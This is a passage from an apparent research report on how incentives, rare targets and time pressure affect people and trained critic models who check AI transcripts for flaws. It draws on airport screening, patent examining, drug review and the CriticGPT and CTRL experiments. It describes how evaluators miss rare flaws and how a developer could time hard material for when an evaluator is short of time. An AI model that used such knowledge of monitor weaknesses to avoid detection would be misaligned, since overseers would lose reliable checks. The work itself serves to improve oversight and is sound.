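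At many airports under EU rules, a screener who finds too few projected threats must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work. The hit rate on projected threats is useful because real threats are almost always too rare for an airport to calculate a screener's hit rate from them.

The value of threat image projection depends on whether the fictitious threats look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images. After correcting for how they had picked the images, the researchers estimated from the ratings that 34% were unrealistic in some way. Some showed a threat passing through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a gun where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected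 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

Screeners at the airport found 88% of projected threats. If they found every unrealistic one, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be about 82%. That difference isn't large, and Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose. They also warn that screeners could learn to look for signs of a projected image instead of for weapons. The average hit rate would then rise while security got worse, which is the same problem as scanning for planted flaws, described in the previous section.

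I would be cautious about treating a high score on projected threats as a measure of how many real threats screeners catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The gap between those miss rates and the high scores shows how much measured performance can depend on the test. Because the results come from different settings, the gap doesn't measure how much projection inflates performance.

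It is less clear whether projection helps screeners find real threats. The software gives them more targets and more feedback, and Becker and colleagues' results make a direct benefit plausible. But they tested students using letters, and they say only that airports may be getting such a benefit. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied realism and didn't test detection.

### How much evidence should a report require?

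When an evaluator sees something odd in a transcript, a record of what an AI system said and did, she must decide whether to report it. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of decisions under noise, the best choice depends on how common flaws are and how much each kind of mistake harms her.

Let p be the share of transcripts that contain a flaw. Let L be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely she would be to see it in a flawed transcript than in a clean one. The odds that this transcript is flawed are then L·p/(1 − p). Her stake in a flawed transcript is the difference between what she gets for catching the flaw and what she gets for missing it. Her stake in a clean one is the difference between what she gets for passing it and what she gets for a false alarm. Reporting is worthwhile when the odds multiplied by the stake in a flawed transcript exceed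 the stake in a clean one, which happens when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (stake in a clean transcript / stake in a flawed transcript).

If her employer pays for plain accuracy, the stakes are equal and only the first fraction matters. At p = 1%, that fraction is 99, so she should stay silent unless the evidence is at least 99 times more likely to come from a flawed transcript than from a sound one. To lower the threshold to 1, the employer would have to make the stake in a flawed transcript 99 times as large as the stake in a sound one.

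The table shows what this means for 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which are flawed. It assumes that how flawed a transcript seems to the evaluator follows one normal curve for flawed transcripts and another, with the same spread, for clean ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, so a higher d′ means the evaluator is better at telling flawed transcripts from clean ones.

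| Stake in a flawed transcript | Threshold | Flaws found, d′ = 2 | False alarms, d′ = 2 | Flaws found, d′ = 3 | False alarms, d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a clean one | 99 | 10 | 5 | 49 | 12 |
| 10 times as large | 9.9 | 44 | 158 | 77 | 117 |
| 99 times as large | 1 | 84 | 1,571 | 93 | 661 |

When paid for plain accuracy, the evaluator with a d′ of 2 maximizes her pay with decisions that miss 90 of the 100 flaws. Her accuracy is 99.05%, while a colleague who passed every transcript without opening it would score 99%. Paying for accuracy therefore makes evaluators very reluctant to report a suspicion and gives them almost no reason to read the transcripts.

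Raising the stakes solves the first problem but causes false alarms that somebody has to check. With stakes of 99 to 1, the less sensitive evaluator raises about 19 false alarms for each real flaw. This may be acceptable if the flaws are severe and each check takes a minute. If each check takes a day, her employer would probably prefer the middle row.

The formula also suggests that the low-prevalence effect is partly a sensible response to the task. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. This strategy is a mistake only for an employer, patient or passenger for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

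Planted flaws also change the threshold. If 1% of transcripts contain real flaws and another 5% contain planted ones that look the same, p rises to 6% and the threshold for plain accuracy falls from 99 to about 16. The evaluator becomes more willing to report flaws, even though the payment for a correct answer stays the same.

### Better searching or more reporting?

A change in pay is enough to shift the threshold, which is the move down the table, but raising sensitivity from a d′ of 2 to 3 requires better searching. An employer who pays more for flaws hopes for both changes. Most of the experiments that can separate the two suggest that the threshold moves more easily than sensitivity.

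Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each block of images, they falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms. They became more willing to report a cancer, but their ability to tell cancers from normal images didn't measurably change, although they took longer to decide that an image was clear. They also reported less motivation than the other groups, so self-reported motivation may be a poor guide to how many targets people find.

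In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues falsely told people that they had too many misses and too many false alarms. False alarms rose, and misses did not fall significantly. Pressing people to reduce both kinds of error therefore seems to have made their performance worse.

Appeals to conscience had mixed effects. People who signed a pledge to search as well as they could missed fewer targets in a letter search, and their sensitivity improved. The same pledge made no difference with mammograms, perhaps because people already took that task seriously. A passage about the medical importance of the work reduced misses with mammograms, with no detectable rise in false alarms. But the measured change was again in the threshold, and the difference in sensitivity was not significant. Each group had only 20 people, so a modest improvement in sensitivity could easily have gone undetected.

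Financial rewards can reduce how often people miss rare targets. Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment by Navalpakkam and others in which rewards for correct answers and penalties for misses reduced the low-prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also finds that reward diminishes this effect. In its first experiment, people searching for several targets at once gave higher priority to more common targets. Paying more for rare targets gives people a reason to change those priorities. However, fewer misses don't by themselves show that people searched better, since a lower threshold for reporting a target also reduces misses.

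I suspect pay improves sensitivity mainly when people miss things because they stop looking too soon. In a letter search, a T is obvious once you look straight at it, so people who search longer miss fewer. A mammogram reader can stare at the right spot and still be unsure, and then a bonus can change her answer without helping her tell whether there is a tumor. In AI evaluation, an explicit threat on page 40 of a transcript is like the T. A passage that could be either deception or an honest mistake is more like the unclear mammogram, and training, better tools or more time with the model will probably help more there than a larger bonus.

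### Reading thousands of AI transcripts

An evaluator who reads transcripts all day is in a similar position to a baggage screener. Nearly everything she reads is harmless, she rarely learns that she missed something, and the worst kinds of flaw may be far rarer than flaws in general. I therefore expect her to miss a larger share of severe flaws during routine reading than in a short test where half the transcripts are flawed. An employer who wants to measure her accuracy should test her with flaws about as rare as they are in her routine work.

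The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to evaluators who read transcripts. In these experiments, participants judged pictures in seconds, and many were students with nothing at stake. A transcript can take many minutes to read, and an evaluator can reread parts of it, search for a word, or ask a colleague. She may also not know what to look for, because unlike a screener, who has seen many guns, she may be the first person to come across a particular kind of misconduct.

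Rarity can also change what people count as a flaw. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts missing rare cases with stretching a category to cover milder cases as clear ones become rare, and examines the role of feedback. A reader who hasn't seen real deception for a month might start to report ordinary vagueness as deception. Her number of reports would stay the same, so an employer who counted them would not notice the change.

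Unlike an airport, an AI company can often change how rare the targets are. Suppose an automated grader reads 10,000 transcripts first and passes 500 to a person, including 90 of the 100 flawed ones. The share with flaws rises from 1% to 18%, and the threshold that maximizes the person's accuracy falls from 99 to about 4.6. But nobody will read the other ten flawed transcripts, which may well contain the strangest flaws, so somebody should still read a random sample of the transcripts the grader didn't pass on.

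Back-checks are less useful for AI evaluation than the Gujarat results might suggest. Auditors there reported nearly a third of readings falsely, so a few back-checks could expose a bad auditor. Suppose an evaluator reads 10,000 transcripts and misses half of the 100 flawed ones. Back-checking a random fifth of the transcripts she passed means rereading about 2,000 to cover about ten of her misses, and a second reader no better than she is will find about five of those. If the company instead plants 200 flaws in the transcripts she reads, it can estimate the share of such flaws she catches to within about seven percentage points.

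## Evidence from performance pay in public agencies

Public agencies have rewarded their staff on measurable results for decades. Officials have a whole career to learn which work is rewarded, while volunteers in a search experiment have little time to adapt. Patent examiners and drug reviewers resemble AI evaluators most closely, because they judge other people's products and can approve a bad one or delay a good one.

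### Patent examiners and the count system

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) employs about 9,000 examiners to decide who gets one. An examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and scientific papers (the "prior art"), and rejects any claim that isn't new or that a specialist would find obvious. The law presumes that applications deserve a patent, so an examiner who can't state grounds for rejection must grant one. A patent granted after a thorough search can look the same as one granted after hardly any, and the same is true of clean reports in AI evaluation.

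Examiners earn "counts" for finishing steps of the work. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property*, a 2025 report by the US Congress's audit office, the first decision on an application earns 1.25 counts and later steps earn up to 0.5. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) explains how the office sets the pace. Each technology has a standard time per application, and each pay grade has a factor that shortens or lengthens it:

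hours allowed = standard hours / grade factor.

Each examiner's time allowance is the standard time divided by a factor that rises with grade. The factor is 0.7 at GS-7, 1 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14, so if the standard time is 30 hours, a GS-7 examiner gets about 43 hours and a GS-14 examiner about 22. An examiner who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of examining scores 105%. In fiscal year 2025, examiners needed at least 95% to be rated "fully successful", and anything below 88% was unacceptable.

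GAO held focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners, who said they could earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. In 2014, a former official told Congress about a saying at the office that an examiner "never got fired for doing bad quality work" if they produced plenty of it. Most of the focus groups thought this was still true.

The office checks quality, but the checks barely affect an examiner's rating. GAO reports that supervisors review at least two of each examiner's decisions per quarter, or about 6% of the total. For examiners at GS-12 and above, the error rate is the number of reviews that find a clear error divided by all the decisions the examiner issued that year, reviewed or not. If a supervisor reviews 6% of an examiner's decisions and finds a clear error in every one, the error rate is only 6%. This may explain GAO's finding that an examiner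 can pass on quality even when all the reviewed work contains errors. Supervisors also don't have to choose cases at random, and they can leave some errors out of the rating. The back-checks in Gujarat avoided these weaknesses because outsiders re-measured a random fifth of readings.

The way an agency reports quality can also hide problems. In 2023, between 92% and 98% of patents met each of the four legal requirements, but only 84% met all four. The patent office had no target for the share that met all four.

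Patent applicants have learned when examiners have the least time. Some examiners told GAO that applicants file broad claims at first and rewrite them after the first rejection, when the examiner has only a few hours left. An AI developer who knew an evaluator's schedule could likewise submit the hardest material when the evaluator has little time left.

### When examiners get less time

Patent examiners are allowed fewer hours per application after a promotion, so researchers can compare the same examiner's work before and after the cut. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) makes this comparison using 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technology group, so newly promoted examiners shouldn't receive systematically better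 inventions.

In the table, the last four columns show the change from GS-7 in percentage points.

| Grade | Hours for an application about AI | Grant rate | Grant rate, adjusted for years of experience | Obviousness as a share of rejections | Share of cited prior art found by the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – | – | – |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 | −2.3 | −2.9 |
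| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 | −2.5 | −3.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 | −4.4 | −4.0 |

Obviousness takes especially long to establish, because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents and argue that a specialist would have done the same. Examiners cut back most consistently on obviousness rejections but not on rejections for unpatentable subject matter, which require no search, as one would expect if they were short of time. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7 examiner, the overall grant rate would fall from 68% to about 54%.

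Another possible explanation is that senior examiners, who can sign off on their own decisions, are less careful when nobody is watching. But the grant rate also rose at earlier promotions, which didn't formally reduce supervision. Growing leniency with age doesn't fit well either, because grant rates jumped at each promotion and later fell as examiners stayed at the same grade. Among GS-14 examiners with nine or more years at that grade, the rate was about 7 points lower than just after promotion. Frakes and Wasserman can't rule out that supervisors informally relaxed their checks at each promotion, but it's hard to see why supervisors would then slowly tighten them.

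The evidence that the extra patents were bad is weaker. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent alive, and they renewed a smaller share of the patents that examiners granted after promotion. The estimated renewal rate after eight years was 42 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. That drop seems too large for the extra patents alone to explain. If the grant rate rises from 54% to 73%, about a quarter of the patents are extra, so even if owners abandoned all of them, the renewal rate would fall by at most 26 points. Either the other patents also got worse or the estimate includes something besides examination time. Renewal also measures whether a patent is worth keeping rather than whether it was valid. The number of citations from later patents had not changed significantly by GS-14.

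*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, measures validity better by checking whether the European Patent Office allowed the same patent. That office has similar legal standards and a reputation for careful examination. The study focuses on "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or how patients take it, and which can keep cheaper generics off the market for longer. After an examiner was promoted, the share of their US secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by roughly 10 percentage points.

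There was no such effect for patents on active ingredients. An active ingredient has a defined chemical structure, which makes the search easier, so examiners can probably do it properly even in less time. The effect on secondary patents was also smaller when the examiner might have had access to a European search report. When the USPTO gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010, the measures of validity for secondary patents improved. That reform didn't involve promotions, so a change in supervision or seniority is a less likely explanation.

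For AI evaluation, the difference between the two kinds of drug patent may matter more than the average effect. An evaluator given half the time might still complete the standard tests properly but do much worse at the searches that need judgement. Her employer could check the standard tests, find nothing wrong and conclude that the shorter schedule was harmless.

Giving examiners extra time can also cost less than the problems it prevents. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that spending 50% more time reviewing one year's secondary drug patents would bring generic drugs to market earlier by a combined 16.9 years. The savings on litigation alone would exceed the cost of the examiners' hours. They caution that weaker patent protection might discourage some new drugs, so the overall benefit is uncertain.

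The harm from a wrongly granted patent also depends on who looks for it afterwards. Feng and Jaravel (2020), in *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, find that patent assertion entities, firms that make money by enforcing patents rather than using them, overwhelmingly buy patents granted by lenient examiners. People who want to misuse an AI system have a similar reason to look for flaws its evaluators missed, so an average miss rate may understate the harm.

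### Examiners who care about the right answer

If examiners earn counts for finishing quickly, why don't they grant everything? Matcham and Schankerman (2023), in *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, built a model of the negotiation between applicant and examiner and estimated it from about 55 million decisions on 20 million patent claims. In the model, an examiner who grants a patent receives

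credits − θ·R,

where R is the share of its claims that she believes she should have rejected and θ is her intrinsic motivation, or how much it bothers her to grant them anyway.

For a typical GS-12 examiner in one technology group, granting a patent that she considers entirely invalid feels as bad as losing 2.25 counts, the credits examiners earn for their work. She would earn only 2 counts by granting it straight away, so she would rather reject it. Matcham and Schankerman estimate that 19% of granted patents contain at least one invalid claim. That share rose to 89% when they simulated reducing every examiner's motivation to 15% of its estimated level. Almost nothing changed when they instead removed all credits after the first round.

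Most of the errors were close calls. About 7% of granted patent claims were invalid, but this falls to 2% when each claim is weighted by its distance from the legal threshold. The lower figure is reassuring if distance from the threshold matches harm, but it may not, since a slightly invalid patent on a best-selling drug could do more harm than a clearly invalid patent on a toy.

The same research also measures the opposite error, which is harder to see because a wrongly abandoned application leaves no patent behind. Schankerman says in *How well does patent screening work?* (Phillips and Schankerman, 2026), a podcast about the version forthcoming in *Econometrica*, that around a third of abandoned applications contained at least one valid claim. About 81% of claims fell short of the legal threshold when applicants first filed them, so examiners also had many claims to reject.

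These results, which suggest that the count system does little harm as long as examiners care about their work, come from a model that covers one application at a time and leaves out the quarterly production targets. An examiner who would refuse to approve a claim she knows is invalid, whatever the reward, may still approve one because she had no time to find the document that would have ruled it out. Caring about the work does more to keep her decisions honest than to make her searches thorough. It can also lead examiners to work longer, since some told GAO that they worked unpaid hours or used paid leave to finish cases, but the hours they can add are limited.

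Leaving production targets out of the model may also affect its estimates of motivation. In the model, the median GS-14 examiner is about 40% less motivated than the median junior examiner. Matcham and Schankerman think this is because examiners become jaded. But GS-14 examiners also have the fewest hours per application, so the estimate could reflect rushed work rather than low motivation.

### A higher quota since October 2025

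Since the start of fiscal year 2026, USPTO examiners have had to reach 100% of their production target, up from 95%, to be rated "fully successful." The USPTO also raised the grade factor for examiners at the top grade, GS-15, from 1.35 to 1.45. The patent law blog Patently-O (2025) expects bonuses to fall, and *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners expect quality to slip.

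The office also now requires supervisors to review at least four decisions per examiner each quarter, up from two, and to look briefly at every first decision by a senior examiner before it goes out. Quality now counts for 40% of the overall rating, up from 30% and equal to production. These changes will help only if the quality score reflects the quality of the work. Under the error formula that GAO described, doubling the reviews would raise the highest error rate an examiner could receive from about 6% to about 12%, so even a careless examiner would still have a fairly low measured error rate.

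In April 2026, USPTO (2026) announced that first decisions had outnumbered new applications for the first time in nearly a decade, and said that it was also improving quality. The first claim is easy to verify, but the second will take longer because courts may not rule on a bad patent for years. Even then, it will be hard to separate the effect of the higher quota from that of the extra reviews, because both began at the same time.

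Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Decreasing the Patent Office’s incentives to grant invalid patents*, recommended the opposite, giving examiners more time. They also proposed limiting repeat applications and changing the fee schedule, because an office that depends on fees from granted patents has an incentive to grant more.

### Drug reviewers facing a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. It agreed to decide on most applications within a fixed time, originally twelve months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. The agency has good reason to meet its targets because Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, although reviewers don't earn a bonus for each decision.

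*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. For drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds that the company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

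FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the same journal, and Carpenter and his co-authors replied that their main conclusion stood. Carpenter and other colleagues published a fuller analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

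Even perfect data would leave some doubt about the comparison, because reviewers may approve easy drugs early and need all the available time for difficult ones, which would have more safety problems under any schedule. The design is weaker than that of the patent studies, where examiners received much the same mix of applications before and after promotion. But drug safety is much closer to the harm that AI evaluators worry about. A dangerous side effect can be too rare to show up in a clinical trial and still injure many people once millions take the drug.

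If the finding is right, the deadline matters most when an evaluator is still unsure. With two days left, she can either disregard an odd result or delay the launch to investigate it. Carpenter's results suggest that approvals made just before a deadline deserve attention. An AI company could check them with little effort by re-examining a sample of the models that passed on the last day.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

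From 2001 to 2005, the government gave English hospitals and ambulance services star ratings that depended heavily on a few targets, especially waiting times. The health service went further than the FDA by threatening individual managers, who could lose their jobs if their organisations had poor ratings.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) shows how some managers met the targets without improving care. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In some services, recorded response times bunched just below eight minutes, much like the dust readings just under the legal limit in Gujarat. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Some patients waited in ambulances outside emergency departments because the four-hour target applied only once they were inside.

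The most serious case they describe is Bristol Eye Hospital, which met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Propper and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010). They compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't adopt the same targets and sanctions. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland, with no apparent decline in other aspects of patient care. The comparison assumes that waiting times would otherwise have followed similar trends in the two countries.

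Both studies can be right, because targets may have made care faster for many patients while a few suffered terrible harm, and 25 patients going blind would hardly affect a national average. AI evaluators can likewise have high average accuracy and still make a few severe misses, so a company that changes the evaluators' rewards should measure severe misses separately.

### Job centres and tax collectors

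Under a US job-training programme that ran until 2000, training centres earned extra funds if enough trainees had jobs on the date the centre recorded them as having left. The centre could choose any date within 90 days of the end of training. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that centres timed these records to increase their awards. A centre could wait for an unemployed trainee to find a job, or record a batch of failures when they wouldn't affect its award. Timing the records this way used up staff time and made the training less effective.

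An AI evaluator paid on a quarterly score could do the same by choosing when to close a case. She might log easy flaws just before the cut-off and leave a puzzling result open until it no longer affected her score. Her employer can prevent this by setting the measurement date in advance, which is easier than finding a better metric.

Tax collectors have an easily measured main task, so performance pay should suit them well. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested this in Punjab, Pakistan. They randomly assigned 482 property-tax units to a control group or to one of three bonus schemes. The bonuses could be large relative to collectors' salaries. After two years, revenue was about 9% higher in units with bonuses. The scheme that rewarded only revenue had the largest increase, about 13%. It did little worse on accuracy and taxpayer satisfaction than the other schemes,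 which rewarded those as well as revenue.

However, the extra revenue came from a small number of properties that collectors had previously undertaxed. Most property owners in these areas paid no more tax but reported paying higher bribes. A collector who can earn a bonus for reassessing a property can demand a larger bribe not to. The same could happen with AI evaluators whose reports can cost a developer money. If an evaluator earned a large prize for a severe finding, a developer would have to offer her more to keep quiet, but she could also threaten to report a doubtful finding. Secret payments are probably rare among AI evaluators, though a promise of future contracts could work similarly.

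### Two experiments with teachers

Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the example of teachers paid for test scores, who might neglect whatever the test leaves out. Two randomised trials of this idea reached opposite results.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 Kenyan primary schools, half of which could win prizes for their teachers if pupils did well in district exams. The prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they didn't come to school more often or set more homework.

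*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports an experiment in government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 schools could earn bonuses based on their pupils' improvement in mathematics and language, while teachers in 100 comparison schools could not. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses.

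The Indian bonuses averaged about 3% of annual pay and the Kenyan prizes roughly 2% to 4%, so the size of the reward doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that reading and arithmetic help children in every subject. This is the case in the multitask model where work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. The Indian tests also included questions designed to measure understanding, so drilling pupils on familiar questions was less useful. In Kenya, teachers could raise the rewarded scores with techniques that helped on only one exam.

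An AI company could look for skills that an evaluator's other work depends on, as schoolwork depends on reading and arithmetic. For example, it could reward an evaluator for clear notes on how a model behaves under pressure, which she would need to find most severe flaws. Paying her for the number of prompts tested seems closer to the Kenyan scheme.

### More freedom or more monitoring?

An agency can also give its officials more discretion and monitor them less. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) compared management practices across the Nigerian civil service with engineers' independent assessments of over 4,700 public projects, such as wells and roads. A one-standard-deviation increase in officials' autonomy was associated with an 18% higher project completion rate, while the same increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with a 14%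 lower rate.

These are correlations. Agencies may introduce monitoring because their projects are failing, or give autonomy to staff who are already doing well. The study also doesn't show what would happen if an agency monitored the right things, because an agency can score highly on incentives while rewarding paperwork.

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with about 600 officials who buy supplies, such as paper and printer ink, for the government of Punjab. Giving officials more freedom from their monitors reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. Performance pay had little effect on average, although it helped where monitors didn't hold up purchases and officials therefore had more control over the result.

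AI evaluators similarly depend on other people. A bonus won't help an evaluator find more flaws while she waits a week for the developer to grant access. But the thoroughness of a search for deception is harder to check afterwards than the price of printer ink. The experiment therefore supports removing obstacles more strongly than it supports trusting evaluators without checks.

### What predicts harm?

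The next table roughly classifies the cases by the strength of the reward and by whether the rewarded and neglected tasks compete.

| Officials | Rewarded | At risk of neglect | Strength of reward | Do the tasks compete? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Decisions per hour | Depth of search | High, since jobs depend on it | Yes, for the same hours | More grants, and weaker patents in hard cases |
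| Drug reviewers | Decisions by a deadline | Late safety discussion | Moderate, and on the agency | Yes, near the deadline | More later safety problems, though the FDA disputed the data |
| English hospital managers | Short waits | Follow-up care | High, since jobs depend on it | Yes, where capacity is short | Shorter waits, little average harm, some severe harm |
| Job-training centres | Jobs at the recorded exit date | Lasting benefit to trainees | Modest | Partly, through staff time | Manipulated dates and less effective training |
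| Punjab tax collectors | Revenue | Honest dealing | High | Yes, for most properties | More revenue and higher bribes |
| Kenyan teachers | Scores on certain exams | General learning | Modest | Probably | Higher scores only on those exams |
| Indian teachers | Mathematics and language scores | Other subjects | Modest | No, they support each other | Gains in all four subjects |

The strength of a reward alone is a poor guide to its effects. Two modest rewards for teachers had opposite effects, and job centres manipulated their records for fairly small awards. Strong rewards probably make harm worse where tasks already compete for effort, but none of these studies varied only the strength of the reward.

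A better way to distinguish the cases is by whether the tasks compete for time or capacity. Examiners, reviewers and hospital managers all had too little of one or the other, so doing more of one task meant doing less of another. A company could ask its evaluators what they would drop if it doubled the reward for reports. If they would drop the search for severe flaws, as people with fixed working hours probably would, the reward is dangerous even if it's small.

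Measurement matters mainly because it affects who checks the neglected task and how soon. The US patent office's own ratings could hardly show that quality had fallen, so researchers had to compare its patents with European decisions. The Indian teachers' employer didn't reward science either, but results in science improved, so an unmeasured task doesn't necessarily suffer. It suffers when people can gain by spending less time on it and nobody notices for years.

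These are only seven cases, from very different countries, and researchers may be more likely to study schemes that went badly wrong or unusually well. The pattern fits the multitask model, but the model also influenced which outcomes researchers measured.

### How closely these officials resemble AI evaluators

Of these public employees, patent examiners do the work most similar to AI evaluation. They average about 19 hours per application, search an enormous space for grounds to object, and approve the application if they find none. The applicant knows more than they do and wants them to find nothing. But grounds for objection are common in patent applications, since 72% of those in Frakes and Wasserman's data received an obviousness rejection. Severe flaws in AI models are probably much rarer, so an evaluator who skips the search is less likely to be noticed. Time pressure could therefore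 affect the detection of severe flaws more than the patent studies suggest.

Examiners and drug reviewers are also more independent than most outside AI evaluators. A patent applicant can't choose a friendlier examiner or refuse to work with a strict one again. An examiner can also block a patent, while an AI evaluator can often only write a report. The patent results show how time and quotas affect people whom the tested party doesn't pay. An evaluator who depends on the developer for access faces pressure from the developer as well.

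Teachers, tax collectors and hospital managers produce results themselves instead of judging other people's, so their cases are better evidence about how people respond to targets than about inspection. These cases are probably more relevant to an AI company's managers, who may face release-date targets and pass the pressure on to the safety team.

Automated graders have no careers and work no unpaid overtime, and a developer can give them more computing time without exceeding a staffing budget. The patent studies may still help show what happens when a grader responds only to credit. In Matcham and Schankerman's simulation, examiners with little intrinsic motivation let through far more invalid claims under the same count system that works tolerably well with real examiners. The system works partly because of the examiners' own motivation, which a developer would not reproduce by copying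 how human evaluators are paid.

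## Machine-learning experiments: models trained to grade and criticise

Automated graders lack the professional motivation that restrains patent examiners, so their behaviour depends much more on the rewards used to train them. Since 2024, researchers have trained graders on several kinds of reward and measured the results.

### How developers train a critic

Developers can reward a judge model for matching a label, but no label can settle whether a critic model's written criticism is good. They therefore reward the critic for something they can observe, such as whether the criticised work improves.

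In a typical training round, the critic reads a task and an answer and writes several critiques, often ending each with a verdict of right or wrong. A program, a person or another model gives each critique a reward R. GRPO, a widely used form of the group comparison described in the first section, then calculates an "advantage" for critique i:

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

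The training algorithm makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Each of the usual rewards leaves out something an evaluator would want.

| What earns the reward | What earns nothing |
|---|---|
| A verdict that matches a label | Sound reasons, or advice that anyone could use |
| A revised answer that passes its tests | Finding a flaw that the writer can't fix |
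| A flaw that an outside check confirms | Passing over the likeliest flaw to look for a worse one |
| A high rating from a human reader | Finding a flaw that the reader can't recognise |
| A low share of false alarms | Reporting a serious flaw that is still uncertain |

Only the human rating can take account of how much harm a flaw would do, and only if the reader notices.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

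*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family trained to review computer code. Most of the training data came from contractors, who inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to run an existing critic on the altered code and check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

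The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT had made itself. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the human reviews were shorter.

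They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic flagged a possible problem, a second person who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did this for 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged.

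Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. To control this, McAleese and colleagues had the system generate 28 critiques of each answer and keep the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

A higher k produces more thorough critiques with more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues don't know which k is best, because finding out would require training a model with the critiques at each setting. Without the search procedure, the trained critic was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT because it had become more cautious. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false complaints.

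Raters also recorded whether each critique was comprehensive, meaning it left out no clear and severe issue. This comes close to measuring whether the critic missed severe issues. But the reward was based on an overall rating that also covered accuracy, brevity and style, and a severe bug couldn't count against the critic if it wasn't clear to the rater.

Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, even on bugs that nobody had planted. This is more encouraging than Becker and colleagues' result with students, in which planted targets mainly helped the students find more targets of the same kind. But the planted and natural bugs were all coding errors in short programs, so the experiment doesn't show that planting one kind of flaw helps a critic find a very different kind.

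### Rewarding a critic when the work improves

Paying people to rate critiques is slow and expensive. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a method for training a critic without these ratings. One model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

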